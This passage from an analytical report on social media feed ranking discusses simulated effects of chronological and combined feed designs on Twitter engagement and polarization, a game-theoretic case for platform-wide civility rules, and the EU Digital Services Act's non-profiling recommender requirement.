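| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| Combined design | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

Because there are about 80 leaders, the chronological feed's gain in diversity is equivalent to each user spreading their retweets over roughly one more leader. The loss of 1.5 retweets is between 3% and 13% of these users' actual average, depending on the month. In about a third of months, the chronological feed increased retweets.

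The combined design came from changing the fitted numbers one at a time. Giving more weight to people with different tastes reduced both segregation and retweets. Reducing the advantage of leaders who post constantly raised retweets, because users saw more from the accounts they already liked. Halving both numbers increased retweets in every simulation, improved diversity in 97% of them and reduced segregation in 76%. However, the improvements in diversity and segregation were only about a tenth as large as the chronological feed's.

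A gain on all three measures means that, within the model, Twitter's feed was not getting as many retweets as it could. This is plausible, since Twitter had no reason to maximize retweets of politicians and news outlets alone. In Moehring's simulations, Reddit's feed also got less engagement than it could have.

The model's main weakness for estimating lost engagement is that it assumes people see the same number of posts whatever the ranker does. In real tests of chronological feeds, people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. The model leaves out this drop, so it probably underestimates how much engagement a chronological feed would lose. It also cannot show whether the combined design would make people visit more or less.

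Other biases affect the size of the benefits. The simulated debate has fewer retweets, less diversity and more segregation than the real data. Simulated differences in diversity are only about half their real size, so the gains in the table are probably too small. One likely reason for these errors is that the model never lets a user retweet a leader they did not retweet the month before. Users therefore lose connections without gaining new ones, although helping people discover new accounts is one of a ranker's main functions.

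In the simulation, leaders also post the same things whatever the ranker rewards, and effects do not spread between users or carry over from month to month. The model therefore captures how a platform-wide change redistributes attention, but not the reactions of creators, friends and rivals described above.

### Should all platforms have to change together?

If much of the lost time goes to rivals, each platform may refuse a change that all of them could afford together. Suppose two platforms each have 100 minutes of a user's time per week. A platform that adopts a civility signal alone loses 5 minutes, of which 4 go to the rival. If both adopt it, the switching cancels out and each loses 1. This table shows the first platform's minutes:

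| | Rival keeps its old feed | Rival adopts the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Platform keeps its old feed | 100 | 104 |
| Platform adopts the signal | 95 | 99 |

Each platform gets 5 more minutes of engagement by keeping its old feed, whatever its rival does, so neither adopts the signal. If a rule made both adopt it, each would lose 1 minute instead of the 5 it would lose by adopting it alone.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues add that some of the benefit of reducing toxicity on a platform goes to other sites and to people who never use the platform, so even a company with no rivals might do too little to reduce it.

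The strength of the argument depends on where the lost time goes. If the user spent only 1 of the 5 minutes on the rival and the other 4 offline, a common rule would reduce each platform's loss only from 5 minutes to 4. The toxicity experiment suggests that most of the time goes to other sites. The small fall in combined time when Stray and colleagues changed three platforms together is consistent with this, but neither estimate is precise enough to confirm it.

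One argument against common rules is that the same signal could affect competitors very differently. If the platform differences Stray and colleagues found are real, a rule requiring civility rankers would favor X over Facebook and Reddit. A rule that covered only large platforms could also push users toward smaller ones that don't have to comply.

A regulator would also have to define civility, and whoever defines it gains influence over which political posts spread. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises "serious ethical and political questions", and those questions are harder when a government makes the choice.

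A rule could also require something that backfires. Chronological feeds increased untrustworthy content on Facebook, and hiding toxic posts worsened mental health in one experiment. If every platform had to use the same signal, researchers could no longer compare platforms that made different choices. If the optimists are right that quality improves retention, platforms need better evidence more than they need to be forced.

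The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a more limited approach, requiring very large platforms to offer at least one recommender that does not rely on profiling users. The European Commission's guidelines also ask platforms to consider making that option the default for minors. This avoids choosing a societal signal for everyone, but the effect depends on how many people use the option. In the Italian simulation, giving a chronological feed to a random 10% of users reduced segregation in 86% of runs. Real users who choose it would not be a random sample, and they may be the people who need it least.
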